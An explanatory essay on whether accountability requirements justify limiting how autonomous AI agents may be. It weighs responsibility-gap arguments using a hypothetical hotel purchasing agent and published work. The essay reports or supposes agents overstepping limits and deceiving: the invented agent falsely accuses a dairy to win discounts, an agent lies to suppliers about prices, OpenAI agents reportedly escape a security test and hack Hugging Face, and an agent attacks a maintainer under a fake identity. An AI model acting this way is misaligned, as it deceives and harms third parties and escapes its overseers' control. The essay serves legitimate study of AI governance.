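# Whether accountability requirements limit how autonomous AI agents may be

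## The argument from accountability to a limit on autonomy

AI agents are programs, built on AI models, that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools such as web browsers, program code and payment accounts. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which it chooses and carries out those steps without a person approving or watching them. Businesses want autonomy because it saves human attention. Accountability means that someone has to explain a harm to others and face consequences for it, but when an agent does damage that nobody ordered or foresaw, it can be unclear who that someone is. This difficulty is the basis of one argument for a ceiling on autonomy, a degree above which nobody may deploy an agent.

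Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, trace the difficulty to a division of labour. A human user sets the goal, and the agent works out the means, revises them as new information comes in, brings in other AI systems and deals directly with the outside world, for example by making payments. Because the agent has this freedom, which they call "solution autonomy", the user can know the goal without knowing what the agent will do to reach it.

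### A purchasing agent at work overnight

Suppose a hotel puts an agent in charge of buying food for its kitchen. The purchasing manager gives it a monthly budget, a payment card, an email account and a list of suppliers, and tells it to keep the kitchen stocked and costs down. At two in the morning, the price of milk goes up. The agent compares offers, orders from a cheaper wholesaler and pays a deposit. It also emails several other wholesalers to ask for a discount, falsely claiming that the dairy whose milk they sell has failed a hygiene inspection. By the time the manager arrives at eight, two wholesalers have stopped taking the dairy's milk, and the dairy is pouring away what it cannot sell.

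The hotel is the deployer, the firm that puts the agent to work. The software company that built the agent is the developer, though in practice several firms may share the developer's role. The dairy is what Reed and colleagues call a recipient, because it suffers the effects of the agent's action but had no part in producing it.

Agents already do most of what the agent in the imaginary hotel does. In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent nicknamed Mona. According to AP (2026), Mona arranged contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café. In an earlier Andon Labs simulation of a vending machine business, an agent gave suppliers false information about competitors' prices to gain leverage. Emrah Karakaya, an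 industrial economist, asked AP who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning at the café.

Mona's mistakes have burdened people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The software developer Willison (2026) objected that suppliers received repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" when the agent wanted to cancel or change an order, and that the Stockholm police had to send back a permit application containing a sketch of a street the agent had never seen. Willison wants human operators to stay in the loop for any outgoing action that affects other people.

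OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, lets agents pay merchants but requires the user to approve every purchase. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) expects that safeguard to disappear and thinks it should, because an agent that needs approval for each purchase is only "a faster checkout button".

### Five levels of autonomy

The best-known call for a limit on autonomy is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, who all worked at the AI company Hugging Face. The paper defines an AI agent as software that can create plans suited to its context in an environment whose behaviour is not fully determined. It ranks systems on five levels according to how much of the program's course the AI model controls. The table lists the levels, with an invented example from hotel purchasing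 for each.

| Level | What the AI model does | Who controls what | Example in hotel purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Has no effect on the course of the program | People control it | The model summarises the day's offers and the program prints the summary |
| Router | Determines the basic course of the program | People: how functions run. System: when | The model sends each invoice either to the accounts office or to the archive |
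| Tool call | Determines how functions run | People: which functions run. System: how | The model fills in the search terms for a price lookup |
| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue and what to do next | People: which functions exist. System: which to use, when and how | The model compares, orders, pays and emails until the kitchen has its stock |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | System | The model writes its own program to bargain with suppliers |

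The hotel's agent is a multi-step agent, one level below the top. The manager chose its tools and left the rest to it. Mitchell and colleagues would prohibit only the top level, which they describe as systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, and they regard the lower levels as offering a better balance of risk and benefit. Their scale does not measure whether anyone is watching the agent, which matters a great deal for accountability. A multi-step agent sits at the same level whether a manager reads all of its emails before they go out or none of them. For the purposes of accountability, an agent is unsupervised if no human reviews its individual actions before or while they happen.

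Their case for the prohibition rests mainly on risk. They assess how rising autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and truthfulness. Accountability is not one of the 14. They find that greater autonomy brings both benefits and dangers for some values, such as efficiency, and magnifies the danger for privacy, safety and security. For example, an agent with access to a bank account so that it can shop for its owner could also empty the account. In early 2025 they reported that technology companies were holding back agents that buy on their own for this reason. Their closing example is a Cold War false alarm in which computers reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people exposed the error by checking one warning system against another. The example illustrates the role of people in catching errors, which is separate from whether anyone could have answered for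 the error afterwards.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) also argue mainly from risk, but they set the limit on autonomy at a different point. They define a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. The hotel's agent does not fit this definition, because its objectives came from the manager. The first of their 12 arguments concerns existential threat, and most of the others concern AI systems with bad or misaligned values.

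An argument from accountability would still hold if evidence defeated an argument from risk. If purchasing agents turned out to harm fewer third parties than human buyers do, the case from risk would weaken, but someone who believes that somebody must answer for every harm would still ask who answers for the harms that remained. An argument from risk would likewise still hold if the demand for accountability were met. A hotel might sign a binding promise to answer for anything its agent does, but the promise would not make the agent less dangerous.

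### Who explains, who is to blame, who pays and who can be found

To say that someone "answers for" the dairy's loss can mean at least four things.

Accountability, in the narrower sense that scholars of government use, concerns who explains. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adopts Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and bring about consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that counted 113 different conceptions of accountability in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. The paper nevertheless finds a common core with three phases: giving information, debating it, and reaching a judgement that may carry a sanction. At the hotel, the manager would give the agent's logs to a food inspector or the dairy's lawyers,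 answer questions about them, and accept the consequences. These might include a fine, but the paper also lists redress, compensation and a guarantee of non-repetition as possible remedies. The hotel could write to the wholesalers to withdraw the claim, compensate the dairy for lost sales, and bar the agent from sending statements about other businesses. The manager can do all of this honestly and in full, even after being asleep when the agent acted.

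A person is morally responsible for a harm, in this sense, when it is fitting to blame them for it. The manager gave an ordinary instruction, the developer's engineers had never heard of the dairy, and no human wrote the false sentence. If blame seems called for but fits none of these people, the case is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Liability, the legal duty to compensate for a harm, determines who pays. The law can impose that duty with or without blame, so the hotel might owe the dairy its losses even if everyone at the hotel behaved well. Wagman finds no settled rule for a similar kind of case, in which an agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, within its spending limit but against the user's wishes. The loss could fall on the user who gave a vague instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the merchant whose own agent extracted worse terms, the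 platform that ranked the options, or the firm that processed the payment.

Traceability is the ability to establish which agent did something and which person or firm stood behind it. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) shows how this can fail even when every record is correct. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the task the user set. The dairy could trace the false email much more easily if it came from an address in the hotel's name than if it came from an anonymous account.

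Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. The hotel may be easy to find but too poor to pay. An insurer may pay without explaining anything, and a developer may explain how its model produced the false claim but owe the dairy nothing.

### The argument in steps

With the hotel in view, the argument for a ceiling runs as follows.

1. Every serious harm must have a person or firm that answers for it.
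2. A person or firm can answer for a harm only if it could foresee and control it.
3. Beyond some degree of autonomy, nobody can foresee or control what an agent does.
4. Human supervision keeps someone in a position to foresee and control what an agent does.

Therefore, agents may be no more autonomous than human supervision allows.

Premise 1 is a claim about how things ought to be, and it covers only serious harms. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) finds that accountability frameworks from Roman tort law to the European Union's AI Act make a related assumption, that every consequential outcome has at least one identifiable agent able to bear responsibility for it.

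The restriction in premise 2 is familiar from regulation. Reed and colleagues observe that regulators assign duties on the assumption that firms can predict the risks they create and take measures against them. They cite the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor for the view that coherent accountability requires the same party to have both knowledge and control at the same time. In the supply chain of an AI agent, different parties tend to have them. Developers are aware of their models' limitations and known failures but not of how customers will use the models, while users understand their own business but may know nothing of those failures. The developer of the hotel's agent might know that it sometimes invents facts when it bargains, while the manager, who could have switched it off, did not know this.

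Premise 3 is the stronger claim that, past some degree of autonomy, nobody has this knowledge at all. In support, Reed and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour can drift as its interactions accumulate, that it may recruit unreliable helpers, and that its explanation of a decision need not match how it reached that decision. In Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society describes a person who gives a task to one agent, which divides it among thousands of others, so that nobody can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions afterwards. The premise doesn't specify the critical degree of autonomy, which Tibebu and Shemtaga try to calculate within a formal model.

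How much autonomy the conclusion would allow depends on what counts as supervision in premise 4. If supervision means that a person approves each action, agents could have very little autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long and complex chains of actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that agents produce streams of tiny, low-stakes actions whose combined effects can be severe, and that continuous review would remove the autonomy for which people deploy agents.

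Looser supervision would allow more autonomy. The Singapore document recommends that humans make decisions at points chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is, and that they monitor agents, review actions in batches and use other AI systems to help with oversight. At the hotel, the manager might approve only payments above a certain sum and messages to unfamiliar addresses. The agent could then work alone through most nights, but it could also have sent the false claim about the dairy without approval, because the wholesalers were already on the list.

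The argument also depends on two assumptions that its wording does not guarantee. First, "answers for" must mean the same thing in premises 1 and 2. If the demand is that somebody pay compensation, but the requirement of foresight and control applies only to blame, the premises do not connect. Second, the conclusion requires supervision to be the only way of keeping somebody answerable, while premise 4 presents it as one way.

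### A cap, a condition or a price

People who share the worry behind the argument often use the same words to recommend quite different things. Some want an absolute cap, which would bar the hotel from running its agent unsupervised no matter what it signs or how much money it sets aside. Mitchell and colleagues propose a prohibition of this kind, though on different grounds. Adewumi and colleagues also propose an absolute prohibition, and they reject the suggestion that it might one day expire.

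Others would allow autonomy only if someone has accepted the consequences beforehand. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) warns that agents without a traceable chain of responsibility must either be "downgraded to tools", with a person confirming each step, or be open to abuse. Because the warning no longer applies once someone supplies that chain, it supports a condition on autonomy rather than a cap. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, whose work *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports, describe two arrangements that could satisfy such a condition. Each agent could be tied to a legally responsible human, or it could have legal personhood and its own assets, from which a court could satisfy a judgment. Andon Labs did something similar on a small scale when its shop-running agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reported that the company itself became their formal employer,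 with guaranteed pay and full legal protections.

The Singapore document sets a different kind of condition when it recommends that agents earn greater autonomy by demonstrating reliability. This condition concerns performance, and an agent with a spotless record might meet it even though nobody has agreed to answer for any serious harm it later causes.

The remaining option is to let the hotel run its agent as freely as it likes and have the law charge someone for the resulting harms, whether or not that party agreed in advance. Wagman suggests charging whichever party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and points to the introduction of chip cards. The card industry made whichever party had not adopted the chip bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave businesses a strong reason to upgrade without forbidding the older technology. Insurers can also quote a price for covering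 losses that fall on a known party. A hotel facing such a charge would weigh the savings from overnight purchasing against the likely bill, and might decide for itself to have somebody check the outgoing email.

Of these, only the cap limits autonomy itself. A condition prevents an agent from operating until someone accepts responsibility for it, and a price influences decisions through the expectation of having to pay. Premise 1, which requires that somebody answer for the agent, gives some support to a condition on its own, but a cap also needs the claims that answering requires foresight and control and that autonomy removes them. Reed and colleagues accept much of premises 2 and 3 but do not conclude that autonomy should be capped. They would keep the firm that uses the agent primarily responsible and also regulate developers and intermediaries, according to what each contributes, knows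 and can prevent.

### Unsupervised agents and ownerless agents

Even when nobody is supervising the hotel's agent at two in the morning, the dairy can sue the hotel, which has an address and a bank account. But if the hotel goes out of business and no other firm takes over its affairs, the agent could keep ordering milk and writing to wholesalers on a server paid for in advance. It would then be an ownerless agent, one that keeps running with no living person or existing firm in charge of it, which poses a separate legal problem.

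Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, draw a similar distinction in a scheme borrowed from medieval English animal law. As Farrar describes it, they sort AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them. Low-risk systems with clear owners are Pomeranians, such as New York City's business-advice chatbot, which told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. High-risk systems with owners, such as software that helps to rank emergency-room patients, are pit bulls. Unowned systems are foxes if the risk is low and wolves if it is high. The hotel's agent is a Pomeranian or a pit bull, depending on its risk, for as long as the hotel survives, however little the manager watches it.

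The wolf category blurs the distinction somewhat, because it includes high-risk systems that lack either meaningful oversight or identifiable responsibility. One case Farrar places near it is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face's platform. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but they still had an owner, and OpenAI was available to answer questions the next morning.

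An agent can also have an owner whom nobody can find. Nguyen and colleagues examine an incident in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, attacked a volunteer who maintained a software project after the volunteer rejected its proposed change to the code. The agent used an invented human identity and its operator could not be identified, so only the agent was visible. To the volunteer, it may have looked just like an agent with no owner. But this was a failure of traceability, which better records might fix, whereas records cannot help when an agent has no owner.

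## Whether every harm must have someone who answers for it

The best-known statement resembling premise 1, "a computer can never be held accountable", comes from a page supposedly used in an internal IBM training course in 1979. It is followed by the conclusion that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, Willison (2025) traced the image of the page to a tweet of February 2017. The person who posted it had found the page among their father's work documents and later lost it in a flood. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding a copy, although branch offices often produced material that nobody archived. The 1979 date therefore rests on the poster's word, though it has since appeared on IBM's website.

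The reasoning on the page depends on the rule that whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it. This is stricter than premise 1, which requires only that somebody answer. A hotel that answers for its purchasing agent would satisfy premise 1 but still break the stricter rule.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021, is closer to premise 1. It asks governments to ensure that ethical and legal responsibility for any stage of an AI system's life can always be attributed to physical persons or existing legal entities, and it advises against giving AI systems legal personality. This demand is sweeping, since it covers every stage and applies even without a serious harm. It is also fairly easy to meet, because a company is a legal entity and a government can pass a law that names one as responsible. UNESCO does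 not derive a general limit on autonomy from it. The Recommendation accepts that people will sometimes cede control to AI systems because the systems work better, and as a rule it objects only to ceding decisions of life and death.

OpenAI published a narrower version in 2023. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, calls for at least one "human entity", which may be a corporation, to be accountable for every "uncompensated direct harm" that an agent causes. It gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and discovers, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld their credit card, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can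 blame the others, and in the worst case the blame falls on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the mistake.

The word "direct" leaves out wider effects such as lost jobs, which the paper treats separately. "Uncompensated" leaves out far more, because read literally, the requirement no longer applies once anyone has compensated the dairy, even if nobody has explained the false email or done anything to prevent another. A public fund could satisfy it for every agent in the country. Shavit and colleagues want accountability in order to create incentives to reduce harm as efficiently as possible, but if taxpayers filled the fund, neither the hotel nor the developer would have any more reason to be careful.

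### What accountability is for

How strong premise 1 needs to be depends on what people want accountability to achieve. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report on driverless vehicles. Besides who explains a harm, who is to blame and who pays, the report covers who has a duty to prevent the harm and who is disposed to take responsibility for what machines do.

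Accountability requirements serve four purposes. Compensation restores what the victim lost, as far as money can. Deterrence gives people a reason to prevent the next harm. Explanation tells the victim and the public what happened, which also helps somebody correct the fault. Cranefield and Oren imagine software agents that give and demand such explanations and use the process to improve how they function. Recognition acknowledges that the victim was wronged and not merely unlucky.

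Suppose lightning burns down the dairy's barn. An insurer may pay for a new one, but there is nobody to deter, physics explains the fire, and no one has wronged the owner. Nobody answers for this serious harm, and few people would think anything had gone morally wrong. Taken literally, premise 1 is therefore false. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) makes a similar point about hurricanes. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, but it does not follow that the hurricane bears the rest. People may still have to answer for poor preparation or a slow response.

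Wild animals are a closer comparison because they pursue goals. A boar that breaks into the dairy's feed store counts as an agent on List's definition, which requires only something like beliefs, something like desires, and the ability to act on them. But the boar cannot judge its conduct right or wrong, so it makes no sense to hold it responsible. If nobody kept or released it, the farmer bears the loss. The hotel's agent, unlike the boar, has a maker and a user. Champagne (2025) argues in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that robots are artefacts people could have chosen not to build, so someone needs to answer for the injuries they cause. A defender of premise 1 can accept the lightning and boar cases and limit the premise to harms from things that people make and use.

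Vaccines are a difficult case for this narrower premise. Manufacturers produce them and health authorities recommend them knowing that a vaccine will seriously injure a very small number of people. In the United States, a federal programme funded by a flat tax on vaccine doses compensates people for certain vaccine injuries without asking them to prove that anyone was careless. New Zealand has gone much further. Since 1974 a public scheme has covered personal injuries from almost every kind of accident, and in exchange injured people have generally lost the right to sue for compensation. Neither country bans vaccines or other everyday products just because nobody is to blame for some of the injuries they cause. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) take a similar view of AI in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They argue that some harms from autonomous machines are blameless, and that what matters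 is whether the machines carry a morally acceptable level of risk.

No-fault schemes compensate injured people well because they can pay even when the person who caused the injury is poor or unknown, and claimants do not have to prove carelessness. How well the schemes deter harm depends on who funds them. A flat tax costs the maker of a safer vaccine as much as the maker of a more dangerous one, so the pressure for safety has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the regulators who decide which vaccines may be sold. New Zealand charges employers higher levies for more dangerous work and can still prosecute those who break safety laws.

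No-fault funds are worse at providing explanation and recognition. A claimant has to show that the accident or the vaccine caused the injury, but nobody has to justify the decisions that led up to it unless a separate inquiry requires it. Because the fund pays victims of carelessness and victims of bad luck on the same terms, victims cannot learn from the payment which they are.

The dairy would get nothing from a scheme like New Zealand's, which covers personal injury and not lost sales. A government could set up a fund for businesses that agents harm, and it might pay for all the milk the dairy poured away. But the wholesalers would still believe that the dairy had failed a hygiene inspection until somebody with authority over the agent withdrew the claim. The fund could not withdraw it convincingly or stop the agent from sending it to other wholesalers the next night, so the dairy would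 still need the hotel to do both.

### Whether blameless harms are a problem

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that it matters much if nobody is to blame for a harm because a machine is autonomous, which is how Königs defines a responsibility gap. Königs also questions how often such gaps arise.

One common argument that someone must answer for every harm is that people have less reason to be careful if it is unjust to blame them, punish them or make them pay for what their machines do. Königs replies with the case of an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. The engineer could neither control it nor predict its behaviour with any precision, but is plainly to blame for sending it out so carelessly. Responsibility gaps can therefore arise only where people took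 due care and meant no harm, so careless and malicious people can still be blamed. Königs adds that it may sometimes be fair to make people pay for damage even when they do not deserve blame.

Another answer, which Königs takes from Robert Sparrow's work on autonomous weapons, concerns respect. Sparrow holds that an army owes its enemies at least someone who can accept responsibility for their deaths, and that an army that fails to provide this treats them like vermin. Königs responds that an army can show respect in other ways, such as with monuments or a minute's silence, and above all by not killing civilians. That might even require autonomous weapons, if they prove better than soldiers at telling civilians from combatants. On this view, saving a single life matters far more than sending a message of respect.

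Champagne objects partly that "responsibility gap", like "calamity", is by definition a word for something bad, so nobody can admit that a gap exists and remain indifferent to it. This settles little because, as Königs had already noted, if the definition includes the badness, the thesis becomes that no such gaps exist. Champagne's point about timing is more useful. Once an autonomous machine is in the world, its makers can excuse themselves by saying that nothing they did caused its particular choice, so any pressure on them has to come before release. Champagne expects companies to prioritize safety only if they have publicly accepted real consequences for whatever follows. But Champagne means autonomy close to free will, and the hotel's manager could not use anything like that as an excuse, because the manager chose the agent's tools and could have restricted its email.

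A better reply starts from Königs's concession that AI is so new and unpredictable that it is hard to say how much effort an engineer ought to put into reducing its risks. Königs also accepts that people will sometimes bear more or less responsibility than they should, but treats this as a problem of knowledge, since a responsible person may exist even if nobody can identify them with confidence. That distinction hardly matters for deterrence, because developers respond to the consequences they expect. If no court can tell whether six weeks of testing were enough, a developer has little reason to test for a seventh. Uncertainty about due care is therefore a reason to decide beforehand who will bear the loss, even though Königs makes a good case that a blameless harm is not an outrage in itself.

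### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher goes further and argues that society should welcome some responsibility gaps. The argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. Danaher's example is a doctor who has the time and equipment to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50.

Danaher describes three ways people cope with such choices. They may persuade themselves that the choice was easy, which rewards self-deception. They may accept the burden, which develops their moral character but exposes them to guilt and to punishment from people who would have chosen differently. Or they may hand the choice to someone else, who then bears the distress. A machine, as far as anyone knows, feels no distress, so handing it the choice could spare everyone. But this works only if other people don't blame whoever handed the choice over,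 which means accepting a responsibility gap.

In a 2022 review for Jotwell, the law scholar Rebecca Crootof illustrates the idea with content moderators, who protect users of online platforms from traumatising material but suffer great harm themselves. An algorithm that did the job equally well would spare them that harm. Crootof credits Danaher with challenging the assumption that accountability is always preferable, but she expects to keep arguing for closing gaps in accountability.

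The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that nobody can shed responsibility by delegating. If hospital managers let a machine decide how much to spend on each treatment, he says, they remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided the money themselves. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself could not be blameless, as when two parties submit a dispute to an arbitrator. Danaher also argues that nobody should have faced blame for a tragic choice in the first place.

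That answer is plausible for blame but not for accountability in general. The managers can explain why they chose this machine and which values it weighs, and they can correct its errors, without feeling guilty about every patient who went untreated, so the gap that remains is mostly in blame. Danaher asks for much of this accountability anyway. Before anyone delegates a choice to a machine, Danaher wants an open discussion of whether the choice is really tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency. Danaher also suggests using social insurance funds to compensate people for serious unanticipated harms.

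The argument also applies only to tragic choices, which are a narrow class of decisions. The hotel's agent faced no such choice when it lied to the wholesalers, because it could have asked for a discount honestly. Danaher acknowledges that firms may abuse the argument by presenting ordinary decisions as tragic ones, and discusses Rubel and colleagues' charge against Facebook. When journalists revealed that Facebook's advertising system had facilitated antisemitic advertisements, the company promised to change its practices but cited the complexity of its algorithm to deny responsibility for what had already happened. Facebook controlled the use of that algorithm and made money from the advertisements.

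### A condition for high-stakes uses

List defends a more limited principle than premise 1. Under it, regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system can itself bear responsibility for its actions or a legal representative has fully assumed that responsibility. Society would decide which settings count as high-stakes. In the terms of the previous section, this principle is a condition on autonomy, not a cap.

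List uses the corporation as a model for holding AI systems responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the law did not treat the company itself as capable of responsibility, and the responsibility it assigned to individuals fell well short of the harm. List proposes holding such organisations responsible in their own right and licensing them for high-stakes work only if they are fit to be held responsible. An organisation is fit if it can judge choices as right or wrong and act on those judgements, has the information needed to judge, and has control over the choice. A corporation with a working ethics committee might qualify, and List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not.

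For systems that do not qualify, List suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm the system does, even if nobody was careless. The food industry is already subject to strict liability. List wants to prevent firms from handing risky decisions to a machine and then escaping the consequences because "the algorithm did it". Even with strict liability, List is unsure whether society should let systems without any moral agency make high-stakes decisions.

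Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, disputes both halves of the principle. One objection is that demanding moral agency could keep useful systems off the market. Human doctors often misdiagnose patients or injure them in treatment, and a diagnostic system might do better without being a moral agent, while regulators monitor its performance and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous. This objection still holds, although part of the support for it is out of date. Da Silva wrote that AI able to reason at all was still largely conceptual, whereas current models can discuss the ethics of a purchase at length. But they may still fail List's requirement that a system act on its moral judgements. The hotel's agent, for example, might explain very well why it is wrong to lie about a dairy and then send the email anyway.

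Da Silva objects to strict liability, arguing that it is unfair to make someone liable merely to fill a gap when, by assumption, nobody is fully responsible for the harm. Damages for a mistaken military strike, for instance, could also be far larger than those in the food industry. A company's directors agreed to their legal role and have some control over the company, but the programmer of a system that keeps learning after its sale may have lost contact with it, and the hospital that bought it may not notice every change.

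This argument is strong where a law imposes the whole loss on an individual programmer. It is much weaker against a firm that accepts liability as a condition of its licence, since nobody compels the hotel to run a purchasing agent overnight, and the hotel keeps the savings. Da Silva considers this reply and allows that the most plausible version would hold those who agreed to answer for a company responsible for what its AI does. Da Silva thinks this makes List's principle redundant, because it is only ordinary corporate responsibility. That redundancy weakens List's claim to have found a principle specific to AI, but it also weakens the argument for a ceiling on autonomy. If ordinary corporate responsibility can cover an autonomous system, keeping someone answerable does not require a limit on the system's autonomy.

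Da Silva's remaining objection is that liability need not be transferred, because a no-fault insurance scheme for medical AI could compensate every patient without making anyone liable. Such a scheme would work best in medicine, where regulators already investigate failures and can take a product off the market. An agent that emails wholesalers has no comparable regulator. Da Silva accepts that similar schemes may not be available in every setting and claims only that one working scheme is enough to defeat a rule for all high-stakes uses. One working scheme does defeat List's rule in that form, but a scheme that only pays compensation would still leave the false accusation against the dairy in circulation.

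Premise 1 therefore needs rewording: when someone deploys an agent and it seriously harms others, a person or firm must be able to explain what happened and repair any harm that money cannot, and someone must pay compensation, whether or not anyone deserves blame. The hotel could do all of this for the dairy even if it had not foreseen the email.

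## Whether an agent's autonomy leaves nobody to blame

The dairy's owner might receive compensation, an explanation and a written correction, and still want to know who is to blame. Premises 2 and 3 are most plausible as claims about blame. People generally deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control, so if nobody could foresee or control the agent's email, nobody seems to deserve blame for it. The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow gave this reasoning its standard form in the 2000s, before agents like the hotel's existed.

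### Matthias on machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias says that a person is responsible for something only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between actions. The manual for an ordinary machine gives its operator this control by specifying what the machine will do. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

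Machines that learn undermine this division. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that studies how people move around an office tower and adjusts itself to shorten their waits. It leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias accepts this excuse, though the manufacturer might still be at fault for failing to warn buyers of the danger.

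Matthias argues that better engineering would not remove the difficulty. The lift system learns by trial and error, so its designers have to permit some errors. It may store what it has learned in a neural network, whose contents engineers can only infer by testing how the system behaves. A software agent also runs where its maker can't observe it, and the maker may not discover a fault until much later. The hotel's agent fits much of this description even if its model stopped learning before the hotel bought it. The manager could not have learned from a manual that the agent would accuse a dairy of failing an inspection.

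Matthias, who introduced the idea of the responsibility gap, concludes that society must either give up such machines or face harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. Matthias considers giving them up unrealistic, and therefore recommends changes in moral practice and law rather than a limit on autonomy.

Matthias's argument is weakest where it deals with statistics. A manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but Matthias dismisses such knowledge in a footnote because it doesn't guarantee that no errors will occur. People don't require that kind of certainty before they blame each other. A driver who races past a school cannot tell whether a child will step into the road, but deserves blame because the risk was too high. Another of Matthias's examples, a system that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples, shows how much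 control people can have over errors they cannot predict individually. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms.

### Sparrow's three candidates

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face war crimes charges, so Sparrow asks whom to charge when an autonomous aircraft does it and considers three candidates.

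The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the armed forces that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the responsibility. More importantly for Sparrow, an autonomous system can learn from experience and make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

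The next candidate for blame is the commanding officer. Sparrow grants that if "autonomous" means only that the weapon is somewhat unpredictable, the officer is responsible for its mistakes, just as an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. But Sparrow argues that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, its orders influence what it does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for its choices.

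The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that blaming something makes sense only if punishing it does, and that nobody can punish a machine unless it can suffer in a way that would move people to sympathy or remorse. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever be able to suffer in this way.

Sparrow rejects all three and concludes that it would be unethical to use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Unlike Matthias's conclusion, this is a prohibition, and it depends on a principle about killing in war that has no obvious counterpart for tasks such as buying milk.

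The concession about artillery limits how far Sparrow's argument applies to the hotel. The agent is autonomous in the sense that nobody approves its steps, but that alone would leave the manager responsible, like the officer who fires artillery. Sparrow's argument would excuse the manager only if the agent had something like ends of its own. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for commanders to control them but cannot be fully responsible for what they do.

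*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI, uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. If an officer gives a child a weapon and the child kills civilians, most people would blame the officer, who knew that this could happen and that nobody would be able to stop it. Some of that blame is surely for recruiting a child, which wrongs the child, whereas the hotel wrongs nobody just by switching on an agent. But the officer also deserves blame for arming someone with unreliable judgement, and that blame could apply to the hotel too.

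### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) object that Matthias and Sparrow concentrate on just one of four responsibility gaps, the culpability gap. It arises when someone causes an avoidable harm but everybody involved has a legitimate excuse. The hotel's manager and the developer might both offer such excuses for the false email. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before AI, by dividing work among so many people that none controlled the result. AI makes the problem worse because its behaviour is harder to predict and explain.

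Their moral accountability gap concerns people's everyday duty to give others reasons for what they do. A doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient how the system reached it. Similarly, the hotel's manager could show the dairy every message the agent sent but be unable to say why it invented a failed inspection instead of just asking for a discount.

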